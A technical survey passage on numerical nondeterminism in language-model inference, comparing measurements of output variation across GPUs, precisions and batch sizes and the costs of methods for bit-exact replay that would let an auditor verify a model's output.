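The most widely cited measurements come from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025). They tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, including two reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They ran the models under greedy decoding in twelve configurations, combining two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They ran each configuration in BF16, FP16 and FP32.

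They scored each configuration on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. They measured variation in accuracy as the standard deviation of the twelve scores. For variation in length, they calculated the standard deviation of the twelve answer lengths for each problem, then averaged over the problems. They also recorded the share of problems on which any of the twelve outputs differed, and the position of the first differing token. The table gives results for one reasoning model and one ordinary model. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems and MATH500 has 500.

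| Model | Format | Accuracy SD, AIME'24 (points) | Accuracy SD, MATH500 (points) | Length SD, AIME'24 (tokens) | MATH500 problems with differing outputs | Average first difference, MATH500 (token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | BF16 | 9.15 | 1.04 | 9,190 | 99.6% | 65 |
| | FP16 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 5,990 | 86.0% | 395 |
| | FP32 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 5.8% | 1,826 |
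| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | BF16 | 1.92 | 0.94 | 119 | 77.6% | 38 |
| | FP16 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 50 | 36.0% | 285 |
| | FP32 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 9.2% | 1,510 |

The 9.15 in the top row is a standard deviation. For twelve scores with that standard deviation, the gap between the best and worst configurations is at least 17.5 points. Each of the 30 AIME problems is worth 3.3 points, so the best configuration solved at least six more problems than the worst. Cooper and colleagues, like Yuan and colleagues in their abstract, describe accuracy as varying "by up to 9%", which understates this gap.

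Much of this variation is due to the small size of the test. If a coin toss decided whether a model solved each of 30 problems, its score would have a standard deviation of 9.1 percentage points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's score had a standard deviation of only about one point, although the outputs differed on almost every problem. Averaging over many problems helps someone comparing models on a large benchmark, but it doesn't help the auditor of the bank's letter, who has only one answer to check.

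Reasoning models' answers varied more in length than ordinary models' answers partly because of the token limits. Yuan and colleagues allowed the reasoning models 32,768 tokens and the ordinary models 2,048, so the ordinary models' answers could not have varied by thousands of tokens. Longer reasoning also gives a model more opportunities to diverge between runs.

FP32 removed most of the variation. Yuan and colleagues call the result near-perfect determinism, which is too strong for long outputs. In FP32, the two reasoning models still diverged on 24% and 30% of the hardest programming problems. The FP32 figures are also less certain than the others, because the share of the reasoning model's MATH500 outputs that diverged is 2.2% in the paper's text but 5.8% in its table. Higher precision makes a flip less likely, but the order of addition can still vary. The same applies to LayerCast, which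 Yuan and colleagues designed to use less memory by storing weights in BF16 and computing in FP32.

These results are consistent with Cankaya's identical reruns because Yuan and colleagues changed the GPU model, the number of GPUs and the batch size, three of the five conditions he held fixed. They also counted a problem as divergent if even one of twelve outputs differed, which gives higher percentages than comparing two runs, the method Khan and Kumar R used.

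Many services pick tokens at random, so Yuan and colleagues also tested random sampling. They averaged accuracy over repeated attempts and compared the averages across six configurations. On AIME, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had exactly the same average in all six configurations in FP32, but in BF16 its averages over 16 attempts had a standard deviation of 0.7 points. For the reasoning model in the table, averages over 64 attempts varied more in FP32 (0.74 points) than in BF16 (0.37). Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of problems. That explanation is plausible, but the benefit of FP32 for sampled reasoning remains poorly established.

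### How far the probabilities move

Comparing output texts misses any numerical change that doesn't change a token, so *Beyond Reproducibility* measures token probabilities. It tested four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters in BF16, on three NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910. Each of ten test questions ran 50 times in batches of 2, 4, 8 or 16, alongside other randomly drawn questions. The analysis tracks the ten most probable candidates for each token and stops when any run produces different text, so that it only compares runs with the same preceding words.

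For about 90% of the candidates, the highest and lowest probabilities in the 50 runs were less than 0.01% apart, while for about 1% the gap reached 5%. These figures understate the variation because most of the ten candidates have almost no chance of being chosen. The noticeable changes were in probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9.

The reason lies in how software turns scores into probabilities. With only two candidates whose scores differ by g, the probability of the leading one is

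p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

and a small change Δg in the gap changes p by about p(1 − p)Δg. If rounding moves the gap by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 changes by 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 changes by only 0.1. The measurements fit this explanation, since the raw scores varied by similar amounts whether the probability was high or low.

The variation was also similar on all four chips and across Google's Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. If this holds more widely, the differences between models in other experiments come mainly from how often a model's top candidate tokens have nearly equal probabilities and how long its answers are. An auditor could then use the token probabilities from a single run to find the words in a letter that a rerun might change.

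The studies report different effects of batch size, but they measured different things. *Beyond Reproducibility* found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found less. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no effect, with the typical disturbance changing by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64. They compared a sequence run alone with the same sequence in a batch, which measures the size of a single change. Yuan and colleagues measured the spread across GPU models and GPU counts at each batch size.

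*Beyond Reproducibility* varied the other questions in each batch, and suggests that outputs vary more in larger batches because of competition for memory and differences in parallel execution. That is hard to reconcile with controls in which identical batches gave bit-identical outputs. More likely, the other questions, which were chosen at random, had different lengths and finished at different times, and a larger batch allows more combinations of these. Cankaya's list of what an operator must record is consistent with this explanation. If a server processes prompts and ongoing answers in the same pass, the operator has to log the length and phase of each request as well as the batch size.

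### Which conditions matter most

Cankaya roughly ranks the causes of variation, with number format at the top and batch size near the bottom, and some of his measurements give an idea of the gaps between them. He replayed A100 runs on an H100 and compared the token probabilities. When he also switched between two INT4 formats, AWQ and GPTQ, the difference was 27 times as large in prefill and 21 times as large in decoding as when he changed only the GPU. Changing the attention software along with the GPU made it about 10 and 5 times as large, averaged over replays in both directions. Adding a change in batch size left the difference about the same as with the GPU change alone, as did changing the number of GPUs in prefill, so neither effect could be distinguished from that of the GPU change.

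It makes sense that switching between AWQ and GPTQ has a larger effect than changing the batch size, because the two methods round the weights differently, whereas a new batch size only changes the order in which the chip adds the same numbers. But even a small numerical effect can change a lot of text. In Khan and Kumar R's tests, raising the batch size from one to four altered 69% of the answers.

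Changes in software version make old outputs especially hard to replay. Between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1, Cankaya measured a 1 to 5% change in hidden states (the activation vectors passed from layer to layer), calculated as the L2 distance between two states divided by their magnitude. For comparison, rounding a single number to BF16 changes it by at most 0.4%. If the applicant disputes her letter two years later, the auditor will need the old software as well as the old model.

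### The models and chips tested

All these experiments used open-weight models, which anyone can download. Outsiders cannot run the same controls on closed models from companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic, because they cannot choose the hardware or the batch. Most of the models were also small. Yuan and colleagues did no large-scale tests above 70 billion parameters, and *Beyond Reproducibility* used one GPU at a time, which avoids variation from combining sums across chips. The large Qwen model in Thinking Machines' experiment and some of Cankaya's models are closer to commercial size.

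The experiments used almost entirely NVIDIA hardware. The Ascend 910 results are an exception, but they cover only token probabilities under changing batches and do not include a control with everything fixed. Cankaya did not test AMD's GPUs, whose matrix units other researchers have already modelled in detail, but he expects his findings to carry over to them.

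## Methods for exact replay and what they cost

An auditor can try to reproduce the rounding errors in the bank's letter, since he cannot remove them. The most direct method is to rerun the computation under the original conditions on the same type of GPU. Other methods either change how the operator computes, so that fewer conditions affect the result, or let the auditor imitate the operator's GPU on an ordinary computer.

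### Recording the setup

An auditor can reproduce every bit of a run on NVIDIA hardware if the operator records the exact weights and the five conditions Cankaya held fixed in his reruns, and if no kernel uses atomic adds. Recording the batch size adds one whole number per step, and the other conditions rarely change, so recording them causes almost no slowdown. However, the auditor needs the same type of GPU and the old software versions used in the original run.

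*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial platform that also ties replay to one type of chip. The operator runs the model on a fixed GPU architecture, signs and encrypts each request and response, and publishes the encrypted record. For a limited time, any observer can demand a rerun, which takes place in a trusted execution environment (a part of a processor sealed off from the machine's owner). Repeating a run produces exactly the same bytes, so one correct rerun is enough to expose a false answer.

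EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here*, the company's account of its own platform, reports that all runs matched on the same architecture and none matched across architectures. The platform uses custom matrix kernels that add in a fixed order, and the company puts their throughput at 95 to 98% of the standard NVIDIA library's. Other researchers have since obtained identical results from different GPUs by changing the software, so the company is wrong to say that the mismatch between architectures comes from physics and that engineering cannot remove it.

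### Fixing the order of addition

An operator doesn't need to record batch sizes if they have no effect. Batch-invariant kernels achieve this by using the same order of addition for every batch, even when another order would be faster. Thinking Machines replaced the kernels for three operations:

- In normalization, one core adds up the squares of a token's whole vector, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle.
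- In matrix multiplication, the kernel keeps the same tile size and tensor-core instruction for every batch and does not split the sums.
- In attention, the kernel cuts the earlier tokens into pieces of fixed length, where a standard kernel may fix the number of pieces to suit the batch. With pieces of 256 tokens, a 1,000-token text always gives three full pieces and one of 232.

These kernels provide run-to-run determinism and batch invariance, but only on one GPU architecture. Cankaya says they reduce throughput by about 20%, while Cooper and colleagues give about 20% as the slowdown for matrix multiplication alone. These figures are not equivalent because a server also spends time on attention and other work, so the slowdown for a whole service remains unclear.

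DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, describes a library of deterministic, batch-invariant kernels in its April 2026 technical report on the DeepSeek-V4 models. These are large mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks. The kernels follow IEEE rounding by default in element-wise operations, and engineers have to opt in to faster approximations. According to Cankaya's summary, the company reports minimal overhead for the library as a whole and negligible overhead for batch-invariant decoding. If the company's measurements hold up, the 20% loss comes more from unoptimized kernels than from batch invariance itself.

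In *LLM-42*, Cooper and colleagues describe a server that generates text with ordinary fast kernels and periodically recomputes the recent tokens in a batch of fixed shape. If the results disagree, the server goes back and continues from the recomputed tokens. This slows only the requests that need determinism, but the method still works only within one GPU architecture.

Batch invariance also has a drawback for some auditors. With standard kernels, the batch size often affects the rounding errors in the outputs. Cankaya considers operators who might hide unreported work by adding requests to a batch, for instance in breach of an international agreement on AI development. Batch-invariant kernels would remove this evidence of the batch size. He suggests that auditors could instead require kernels whose results depend on the property they need to check.

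### Adding precision

LayerCast, the method of Yuan and colleagues, makes rounding errors smaller without changing the order of addition. It converts each matrix of BF16 weights to FP32 just before using it. Yuan and colleagues report that running a model entirely in FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32.

This method makes changes to the text rare but doesn't rule them out. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, fewer than 3.4% of problems produced diverging outputs. Cooper and colleagues tested it with three models and four sets of problems on an A100, an L40S and an H100, using one GPU at a time. At most 0.51% of problems gave different text on different GPUs, compared with 31 to 100% in plain BF16.

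Cooper and colleagues also explain why extra precision can't bring this figure reliably to zero. They measured the gap between the top two token scores at 2.6 million positions. For small values of x, the share of positions with a gap below x was about ρx, where ρ lay between 0.06 and 0.17 depending on the model. If changing the GPU shifts the gap by Δ, a flip requires the shift to be larger than the gap and to favor the second token, which happens half the time. The chance of a flip at one token is therefore about

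p = ½ρ|Δ|

and the chance that a text of L tokens diverges is

1 − (1 − p)^L

Reducing the rounding error tenfold therefore makes flips ten times rarer, but some still occur however small the error. Cooper and colleagues used the full measured distributions to predict divergence rates, and their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the observed rates.

The median shift between GPUs was 0.063 in BF16 and 0.000018 with LayerCast between the A100 and the L40S. As a rough illustration, if ρ is 0.1, a 1,000-token letter would have about a 96% chance of diverging in BF16 and a 0.09% chance with LayerCast. For a reasoning model that writes 30,000 tokens, the chance with LayerCast would rise to nearly 3%.

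The internal values usually differ even when the text matches. With LayerCast, the gap between the top two scores was bit-for-bit identical on the A100 and the L40S at only 4% of positions.

LayerCast also saves less than its storage format suggests. It writes a temporary FP32 copy of each matrix to memory and then reads it back, so the slowest part of decoding, reading the weights, moves as many bytes as in full FP32. Cooper and colleagues also found that the published code left the final matrix, which produces the token scores, in FP32. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, this wastes about a gigabyte.

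### An earlier method that stored rounding decisions

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, used extra precision to reproduce a model's training exactly. The trainer computes in FP64, which has 52 fraction bits, and rounds to FP32 after each layer. Results from two GPUs usually differ only in the last FP64 bits, so rounding normally removes the difference.

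Rounding fails to make the two results match when they lie on either side of a rounding boundary. Suppose the format held only whole numbers, and the trainer's GPU computed 2.499 while the auditor's computed 2.501. They would round to 2 and 3. The trainer therefore stores the direction in which it rounded, and the auditor copies it. But copying every direction would cause new errors. If the trainer had 2.999 and rounded up to 3, an auditor with 3.001 who also rounded up would get 4. So the trainer stores a direction only when its result is far enough from a number the format can hold, and otherwise records that the auditor should round as usual.

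Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on three NVIDIA GPU types, the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The weights matched exactly for every pair of GPUs. When they used rounding alone, without the stored decisions, the models diverged.

The trainer's time rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 and the auditor's by 1.3 to 1.7. Storage was the larger problem. One training step of ResNet-50 produced 91 to 96 megabytes of compressed decisions, or more than 7 terabytes over the 100 passes through the data. Almost all of this was unnecessary because the auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, but nobody knew in advance which values those would be.

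A dishonest trainer who knows which GPU the auditor uses could also exploit the stored decisions, by finding the few values where the decision matters, trying different combinations and keeping the model they like best. Srivastava and colleagues think this is unlikely to do much harm, because all these models come from the agreed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

### Fixing the order and adding precision together

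ReproFuse, the system that Cooper and colleagues propose in place of LayerCast, also computes in FP32 but fixes the order of addition. Linear layers make up most of a model's computation, and ReproFuse runs their matrix multiplications on the GPU's general-purpose cores because tensor cores differ between GPU generations. It uses the fused multiply-add instruction, which multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds once. The IEEE standard specifies the result exactly, so every GPU that follows the standard returns the same bits. The cores read the weights in BF16 and convert them internally, without LayerCast's temporary copy.

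The order of addition then depends only on the shape of the matrices. If a long sum needs several cores, ReproFuse splits it into a number of segments set by its length and adds the partial results in ascending order.

To see which of these restrictions matter, Cooper and colleagues removed them one at a time:

- An automatic tuner, which times several kernel configurations and keeps the fastest, agreed on all three GPUs for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on the same A100 changed its choice for one shape.
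- A common rule that sets the number of segments by the number of cores chose 2 for the A100, 8 for the L40S and 16 for the H100 in the same multiplication.
- When the cores combined their partial results with atomic adds, 50 runs gave 50 different results in 15 of 18 combinations of shape and GPU.
- With tensor cores allowed, none of the nine shapes gave identical results on all three GPUs. The tensor cores used TF32, a format that keeps only ten fraction bits of each input. Turning TF32 off in PyTorch had no effect on kernels written in Triton, the language ReproFuse uses, so a program that appears to run in FP32 may silently use lower precision.

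With every restriction in place, the linear layers gave identical bits on all three GPUs for every shape tested. The full models produced exactly the same text on every GPU in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and problem set. In the other, one problem diverged, at one of 381,426 tokens. Cooper and colleagues traced the divergence to the H100's attention kernel, which ReproFuse does not control. ReproFuse also leaves normalization and token selection to standard software.

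This gap matters more to someone who needs the activations than to someone who needs only the text. The difference between the top two scores was bit-identical at 98.4% of positions between the A100 and the L40S, but at only 9.6% between those GPUs and the H100. The tests used one GPU at a time, so they don't cover the partial sums that large models combine across chips.

The linear layers are batch-invariant for batches of up to 64 rows. At 65 rows, a different kernel configuration runs and the output bits change. An auditor therefore can't save time by running the prompt and the finished letter through the model in one pass, because together they exceed 64 tokens.

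ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, but its matrix kernels took 2.4 times as long as the same kernels with TF32 tensor cores at a typical decoding shape, and 5.6 times as long in prefill. Tensor cores are even faster in BF16, so the slowdown compared with a normal server is probably larger, at least for long prompts. The other restrictions added little time. Fixing the kernel configurations typically made multiplications take 1.4% longer, and batch invariance added 2 to 9% at a batch size of 32 on two of the GPUs.

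Avoiding tensor cores also removes the H100's main advantage. In one model, the L40S was faster than the H100 on four of five types of linear layer, partly because its general-purpose cores have higher FP32 throughput and partly because the small decoding batches left much of the H100 idle.

### Emulating the chip

An auditor without a suitable GPU can reproduce the GPU's arithmetic in software. The operator then keeps its normal kernels and speed, and the auditor does most of the extra work.

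Hawkeye, the system built by Badash and colleagues, uses a fixed sequence of tests to work out how a tensor core adds. Besides the tests for internal precision and truncation described earlier, it includes one for the order of addition. The researchers set a subset of the products to values of about plus or minus a million that cancel exactly, and set all the other terms to about a millionth. If the chip adds up the subset separately, the large values cancel before any small ones are added, and the result is the same as if the subset had been zero. Otherwise the chip truncates some of the small values and the result changes. The test showed that the A100's generation adds products in blocks of eight and the H100's in blocks of 16.

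Further tests examine how the tensor core handles extreme values. Subnormal numbers, which are too close to zero to have the usual leading 1 in their binary digits, carry fewer significant bits. The tensor core does not restore the lost precision after multiplying them, so small terms added to such a product disappear more easily. In BF16, a sum inside the tensor core may temporarily exceed the largest FP32 number. The final result is still correct if later terms in the same block bring the sum back into range; otherwise it becomes infinity.

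Badash and colleagues describe tests on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 tiles, all of which they reproduced exactly. They also claim complete success with 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, but they describe no tests at that size. Size matters because software decides how a large multiplication combines its tiles. To replay a real model, an auditor needs to know both which GPU the operator used and which kernel the operator's library chose. Badash and colleagues say that the auditor needs to know only the GPU, but that is enough only to emulate one tensor-core instruction.

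Hawkeye took between 41 and 53 seconds to run one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix multiplication on an Apple M4 Pro processor. At that speed, the matrix arithmetic for a 1,000-token letter from a model with 8 billion parameters would take about an hour and a half, not counting the prompt, which is acceptable for one disputed letter. But Hawkeye does not yet cover attention or whole models.

Cankaya's emulator covers those parts for one small model, Qwen3-4B. He identified the kernels by querying NVIDIA's cuBLAS library and cataloging which one the library selects for each matrix shape. Every kernel in the catalog used one of four orders of addition. He also recorded the hardware's approximate exponential for every possible 32-bit input in a 4-gigabyte table.

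Attention required the most detailed emulation. FlashAttention processes the earlier tokens in blocks, keeping a running maximum score and a running sum of exponentials. When the maximum rises, it rescales the previous results, which adds rounding. NVIDIA's compiler also merges a multiplication and an addition into a single instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. The emulator has to reproduce each of these details.

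The emulator matched the A100 on all 71 million intermediate values compared for an attention block processing 4,000 tokens. For the feed-forward block, the other main part of each layer, it matched the A100, L40, L40S and H100 when these ran CUTLASS, an open NVIDIA kernel library. It also matched an A100 on a complete pass through all 36 layers, with texts of 32 and 250 tokens. The auditor therefore gets activations that are exact to the last bit. If the operator saved a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of one vector near the end of the computation, a matching hash would confirm nearly all the computation before it.

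The emulator has several important gaps:

- **Proprietary kernels.** On the H100 with 100 tokens, 37.9% of the values from one matrix multiplication were wrong, because cuBLAS had chosen a kernel whose order of addition Cankaya had not worked out.
- **Decoding.** The reported tests process between 32 and 8,000 tokens in one pass. The bank's letter came from token-by-token decoding, which often uses other kernels.
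- **Mixture-of-experts models.** Most leading models are of this type, but the emulator does not support them. Cankaya inspected the code of one such model and found no new kind of arithmetic, so an extension looks feasible.
- **Training.** The backward pass may use atomic adds, whose order an emulator cannot predict.

Cankaya estimated, but did not measure, how much computing power routine checks would need if an auditor checked a random sample of requests to a large model each day. Counting only the basic arithmetic, a sample of 3,200 average-length requests would occupy about three server processors, while 32,000 much longer requests would occupy 275. He adds that emulation probably multiplies both figures by at least ten. The larger sample would then need at least 2,750 processors, more than the "tens to hundreds" he gives elsewhere in the paper.

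Even the factor of ten may be optimistic, because it depends heavily on an efficient emulator that nobody has yet demonstrated. At Hawkeye's measured speed, the smaller sample would take about 16,000 M4 Pro processors a full day. The number needed in practice could be lower, since Hawkeye's code is not optimized and a server processor is much more powerful.

### Replacing floating point with integers

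Integer addition gives the same total in any order, so a model that computes only with integers avoids discrepancies caused by the order of addition. *On the Foundations of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents an engine that runs models this way. In 82 tests on models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, its outputs were bit-identical on ARM and x86, the two main families of general-purpose processors. Four machines in different places also produced identical outputs.

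*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes a similar engine, tritify, in more detail. Tritify converts each weight to an integer between −265,720 and 265,720, with one scale for the whole matrix. It adds up the products in 64-bit integers, which are large enough to prevent overflow. It takes exponentials from integer lookup tables and uses an integer square root for normalization.

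Karim points out that using integers doesn't by itself guarantee exact replay. Rescaling an integer still involves rounding, so the software also has to specify the rounding rule, the size of every integer, what happens on overflow, and the order of operations other than addition. He adds that floating point can be reproducible too if the software fixes the order of addition.

The small model Qwen2.5-0.5B gave identical scores on an Apple and an AMD processor. Karim also split GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 107 billion parameters, among three machines, none of which had enough memory to hold it all. The results matched a single-machine run at every layer. On GPUs, he has shown bit-identical results for only one matrix multiplication, not a whole model.

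The engine is slow and needs a lot of memory. Processing 512 tokens with the half-billion-parameter Qwen model took 11.4 seconds after optimization. The weights of GLM-4.5-Air take up 427 gigabytes, twice as much as in BF16. Karim does not claim that the engine is faster than ordinary inference.

Batching could also cause a problem. Tritify sets the scale of each group of activations from the largest value in it. If a server put several customers' requests into one group, a large value in one request could change the rounding in the others. The integer sums would still be exact, but the result would not be batch-invariant. A server could avoid this by using a separate scale for each request.

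An integer engine cannot replay a letter that a normal GPU has already produced, because it runs a slightly different model. In one test, the integer model's most probable token matched the floating-point version's at 509 of 512 positions. To make the letters replayable on an integer engine, the bank's supplier would have to use the integer version to write them.

### Is determinism necessary and sufficient for trust?

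*On the Foundations of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* makes a much broader claim, which it calls the Determinism Thesis: inference that gives identical results on every platform is both necessary and sufficient for trustworthy AI. It introduces a measure of non-determinism called trust entropy, H, and puts the probability that verification fails at exactly

1 − 2^(−H)

This formula can be read as describing an honest operator who could have produced any of 2^H equally likely outputs. The auditor reruns the request once and accepts only an exact match. If H is 0, there is one possible output and the operator always passes. If H is 3, there are eight, and the operator fails seven times out of eight.

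On this reading, the formula is a good argument against demanding exact matches from a system that can't produce them. It does not show that determinism is necessary, because an auditor can use other checks, such as comparing token probabilities and allowing small differences. A much smaller model would usually produce larger differences. Cankaya prefers exact checks but accepts that statistical ones can limit how much an operator hides, though not to zero.

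Exact checks are possible even when results differ between platforms, as they do among the GPUs that Cankaya emulated. Once an auditor knows the GPU, the software and the batch sizes, only one set of values is correct, and the auditor can compute it.

The claim that determinism is sufficient is even weaker. Suppose the bank's model refuses loans partly because of the applicant's postcode. A deterministic engine would reproduce each refusal exactly on every machine, and the auditor's hash would match the operator's. The auditor would then know what the model had computed, but to find out whether the postcode influenced it, he would still have to interpret the activations or test the model with different postcodes.

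The paper also emphasizes that comparing two hashes takes the same short time however large the model is, but the auditor first has to obtain the second hash, usually by recomputing the whole letter. Karim is more cautious about his engine. He leaves a guarantee against dishonest servers to future work and notes that a server running the model can still see the customer's data.

The table shows which kinds of reproducibility each method provides.

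| Method | Run-to-run determinism | Batch invariance | Cross-hardware reproducibility | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the setup | Yes, without atomic adds | No; the auditor restores the batch size | No, except between some closely related GPUs | Matching GPU and old software |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Yes | Yes | No | About 20% in one account; small according to DeepSeek |
| LayerCast | Yes, with standard deterministic kernels | No, though the text rarely changes | No, though the text rarely changes | FP32 memory traffic |
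| Stored rounding decisions (training) | Yes | Not tested; both sides use the same batches | Yes, on three GPU types | Terabytes of storage |
| ReproFuse | Yes in tests | Linear layers, up to 64 rows | Linear layers only, on three GPU types | No tensor cores in linear layers |
| Emulation on a CPU | Reproduces a recorded run without atomic adds | No; the auditor needs the batch size | The auditor needs no GPU, but GPUs still differ | Slow replay and detailed knowledge of kernels |
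| Integer inference | Yes | Only if each request has its own scale | Yes on ARM and x86 processors | Slow; the operator must serve the integer model |

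## Comparisons with chips that schedule every operation in advance

On a GPU, the order of addition depends on which kernel a library chooses while the model runs, and sometimes on which thread arrives first. The company Groq designed a chip that avoids both dependencies through static scheduling, in which the compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions, fixes the clock cycle of every operation before the run starts. In December 2025 NVIDIA licensed the technology and hired most of Groq's engineers in a $20 billion deal, and it now builds the chips to work alongside its GPUs. If the bank's supplier used these chips, the auditor might be able to replay the letter without most of the records that a GPU replay requires.

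### From a run-time scheduler to a timetable

Suppose a layer has to add two vectors. On a GPU, the software launches thousands of threads in blocks, and a hardware scheduler assigns each block to a core that has room. Inside the core, a second scheduler picks a group of threads whose data have arrived. Some of the data may be in a cache, a small fast memory near the core, while the rest has to come from the GPU's main memory, which takes hundreds of cycles. Other threads run in the meantime to keep the core busy, but nobody can predict the cycle on which a given addition will happen.

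*Think Fast* (Abts, Ross and colleagues, 2020) describes how the first Groq chip does the same job. The chip has no caches and no arbiters (circuits that decide which of two units uses a shared resource first). It keeps its weights in about 230 megabytes of on-chip memory, so every read takes a known number of cycles. The chip consists of vertical strips, each doing one kind of work, such as storing data, vector arithmetic or matrix multiplication. Data flow across the strips one step per cycle.

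To add vectors X and Y, the compiler issues four instructions: two reads, an addition and a write. It times the reads so that both vectors reach the arithmetic strip on the same cycle, and if one read has to start later, it inserts a delay of exactly the number of cycles needed. The hardware does not check that the vectors have arrived. If the addition came one cycle late, the vectors would already have moved past the strip, or another result would have overwritten them.

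Groq's approach makes the control hardware simple. The circuits that issue instructions take up less than 3% of the first chip's area. But the compiler has to track the state of the whole chip, and a model whose weights exceed the on-chip memory has to be spread over many chips.

Google's TPU lies between the two designs. Its main component is a systolic array, a grid of cells through which data move in lockstep. Each cell usually holds one weight. Activations enter from the side and move one cell per cycle. Each cell multiplies the passing activation by its weight, adds the product to a partial sum from the cell above, and passes the new sum down. Threads cannot race, because the position of the cells fixes the order of addition. But an array 128 cells high needs 32 passes to add up the 4,096 products in one of the letter's activations, and the compiler determines how to combine the partial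 sums. The compiler also plans most of the data movement. Unlike Groq's compiler, it cannot schedule every cycle, because the TPU has to wait for weights from external memory, and the delays vary slightly.

Groq's first chip also multiplies matrices on grids. It has four, each 320 cells by 320. The same sum would take 13 passes. The grids multiply either INT8 values, adding the products as 32-bit integers, or FP16 values, adding the products in FP32. The way the compiler divides a sum into passes can affect the rounding with FP16 but not with INT8.

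### Predictable timing and identical numbers

Groq's *Determinism and the Tensor Streaming Processor*, a company document, promises both predictable timing and repeatable numerical results. These are separate properties. Cankaya's repeated GPU runs gave identical bits, although the threads are unlikely to have finished at the same times in each run. Conversely, two versions of a program on a Groq chip could each take exactly a million cycles on every run but add the same products in different orders, so their results could differ in the last digits.

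Static scheduling should make the same program deterministic from run to run, even for operations where GPU libraries use atomic adds. The compiled program is also useful evidence for an auditor because it lists every operation in order, whereas Cankaya had to work out which kernels NVIDIA's library selects for each matrix shape. An operator could archive the program and publish its hash, and the auditor could later run it on another chip of the same type.

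Results are harder to reproduce when the setup changes. In the table below, the GPU column relies on the measurements already described. The other two columns are inferred mainly from the chips' designs, which is weaker evidence than comparing the output bits.

| Change | NVIDIA GPU with standard software | TPU | Groq chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same bits, unless a kernel uses atomic adds | Same bits expected | Same bits expected; Groq promises this |
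| Compiler or library version | Often different | May differ | May differ, but the old program can still run |
| Batch shape | Often different | May differ | Depends on whether each shape has its own program |
| Number of chips | Different if chips share a sum | Different if chips share a sum | Different if chips share a sum |
| Chip generation | Usually different; H100 and H200 matched | May differ | May differ |

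Abts and colleagues explain that the compiler must sometimes choose among several ways to carry out an operation. A later version of the compiler may choose a different one, so the version matters.

Batch size may still affect results on these chips, depending on how the server handles it. A compiler that schedules every cycle has to know the sizes of the matrices. A server could use one program for a fixed number of requests and pad the empty places, which would keep the order of addition the same however many customers were waiting. It could also keep separate programs for small and large batches, which might round differently. The first Groq chip partly avoids this choice because its designers aimed for efficiency at a batch size of one, and other customers can't affect a request that runs alone.

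Exact timing might also give an auditor a check that identical numbers do not. Groq's compiler calculates a program's running time in advance, so a smaller model secretly substituted for the contracted one would normally finish too early. But a dishonest operator could hide the substitution by adding idle cycles.

### Measurements on GPUs and a Groq chip

*Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) directly compares GPUs with Groq's language processing unit (LPU), but only on speed. It measures variation only on the GPUs, excluding the LPU because its hardware "operates deterministically". The paper therefore gives good evidence about the GPUs but none about whether the LPU returns identical bits. Two of the six authors worked for a Groq company.

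Shanmugavelu and colleagues tested the PyTorch operations whose documentation warns of varying results, running each one 10,000 times on an H100 under many settings. Nine of them gave varying results. The largest average relative difference was about five parts in a million, for index_add, which adds the rows of one table to selected rows of another. Several rows may go to the same destination, and the GPU combines them with atomic adds. When the researchers asked PyTorch for a deterministic version of a related operation, they got an error, although the documentation had led them to expect that such a version existed.

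They also trained a small graph neural network, a model that uses links between items, to sort 2,708 scientific papers into seven subjects. The index_add operation was the only source of variation. They trained 1,000 copies, which all ended with different weights but similar losses. The next table shows how much the outputs varied with deterministic operations in training, inference (running the trained model), both or neither.

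| Training | Inference | Output values that differed | Average relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Deterministic | 0% | 0 |
| Deterministic | Non-deterministic | 12% | 2.6 millionths |
| Non-deterministic | Deterministic | 16% | 4.3 millionths |
| Non-deterministic | Non-deterministic | 21% | 5.1 millionths |

The LPU looks strongest on the speed of deterministic computation. On the H100, index_add took 161 microseconds in its deterministic version and 12.8 in its ordinary version, compared with 12.0 on the LPU. One inference with the whole graph network took 3.92 milliseconds on the H100 with deterministic operations, 2.17 without them and 0.066 on the LPU. The LPU was therefore about 33 times faster than the faster GPU version, but a network this small uses very little of an H100's capacity, so the ratio is a poor guide to how the chips would compare on large language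 models.

Deterministic operations don't have to be much slower on a GPU, either. Shanmugavelu and colleagues also timed several ways to add up 4.2 million numbers. The best deterministic method was 0.2% slower than the fastest non-deterministic one on a V100 and 4.5% slower on a GH200. On an AMD GPU, the fastest method was deterministic. The twelvefold slowdown for index_add is therefore probably due more to how PyTorch implements that operation than to the fixed order itself.

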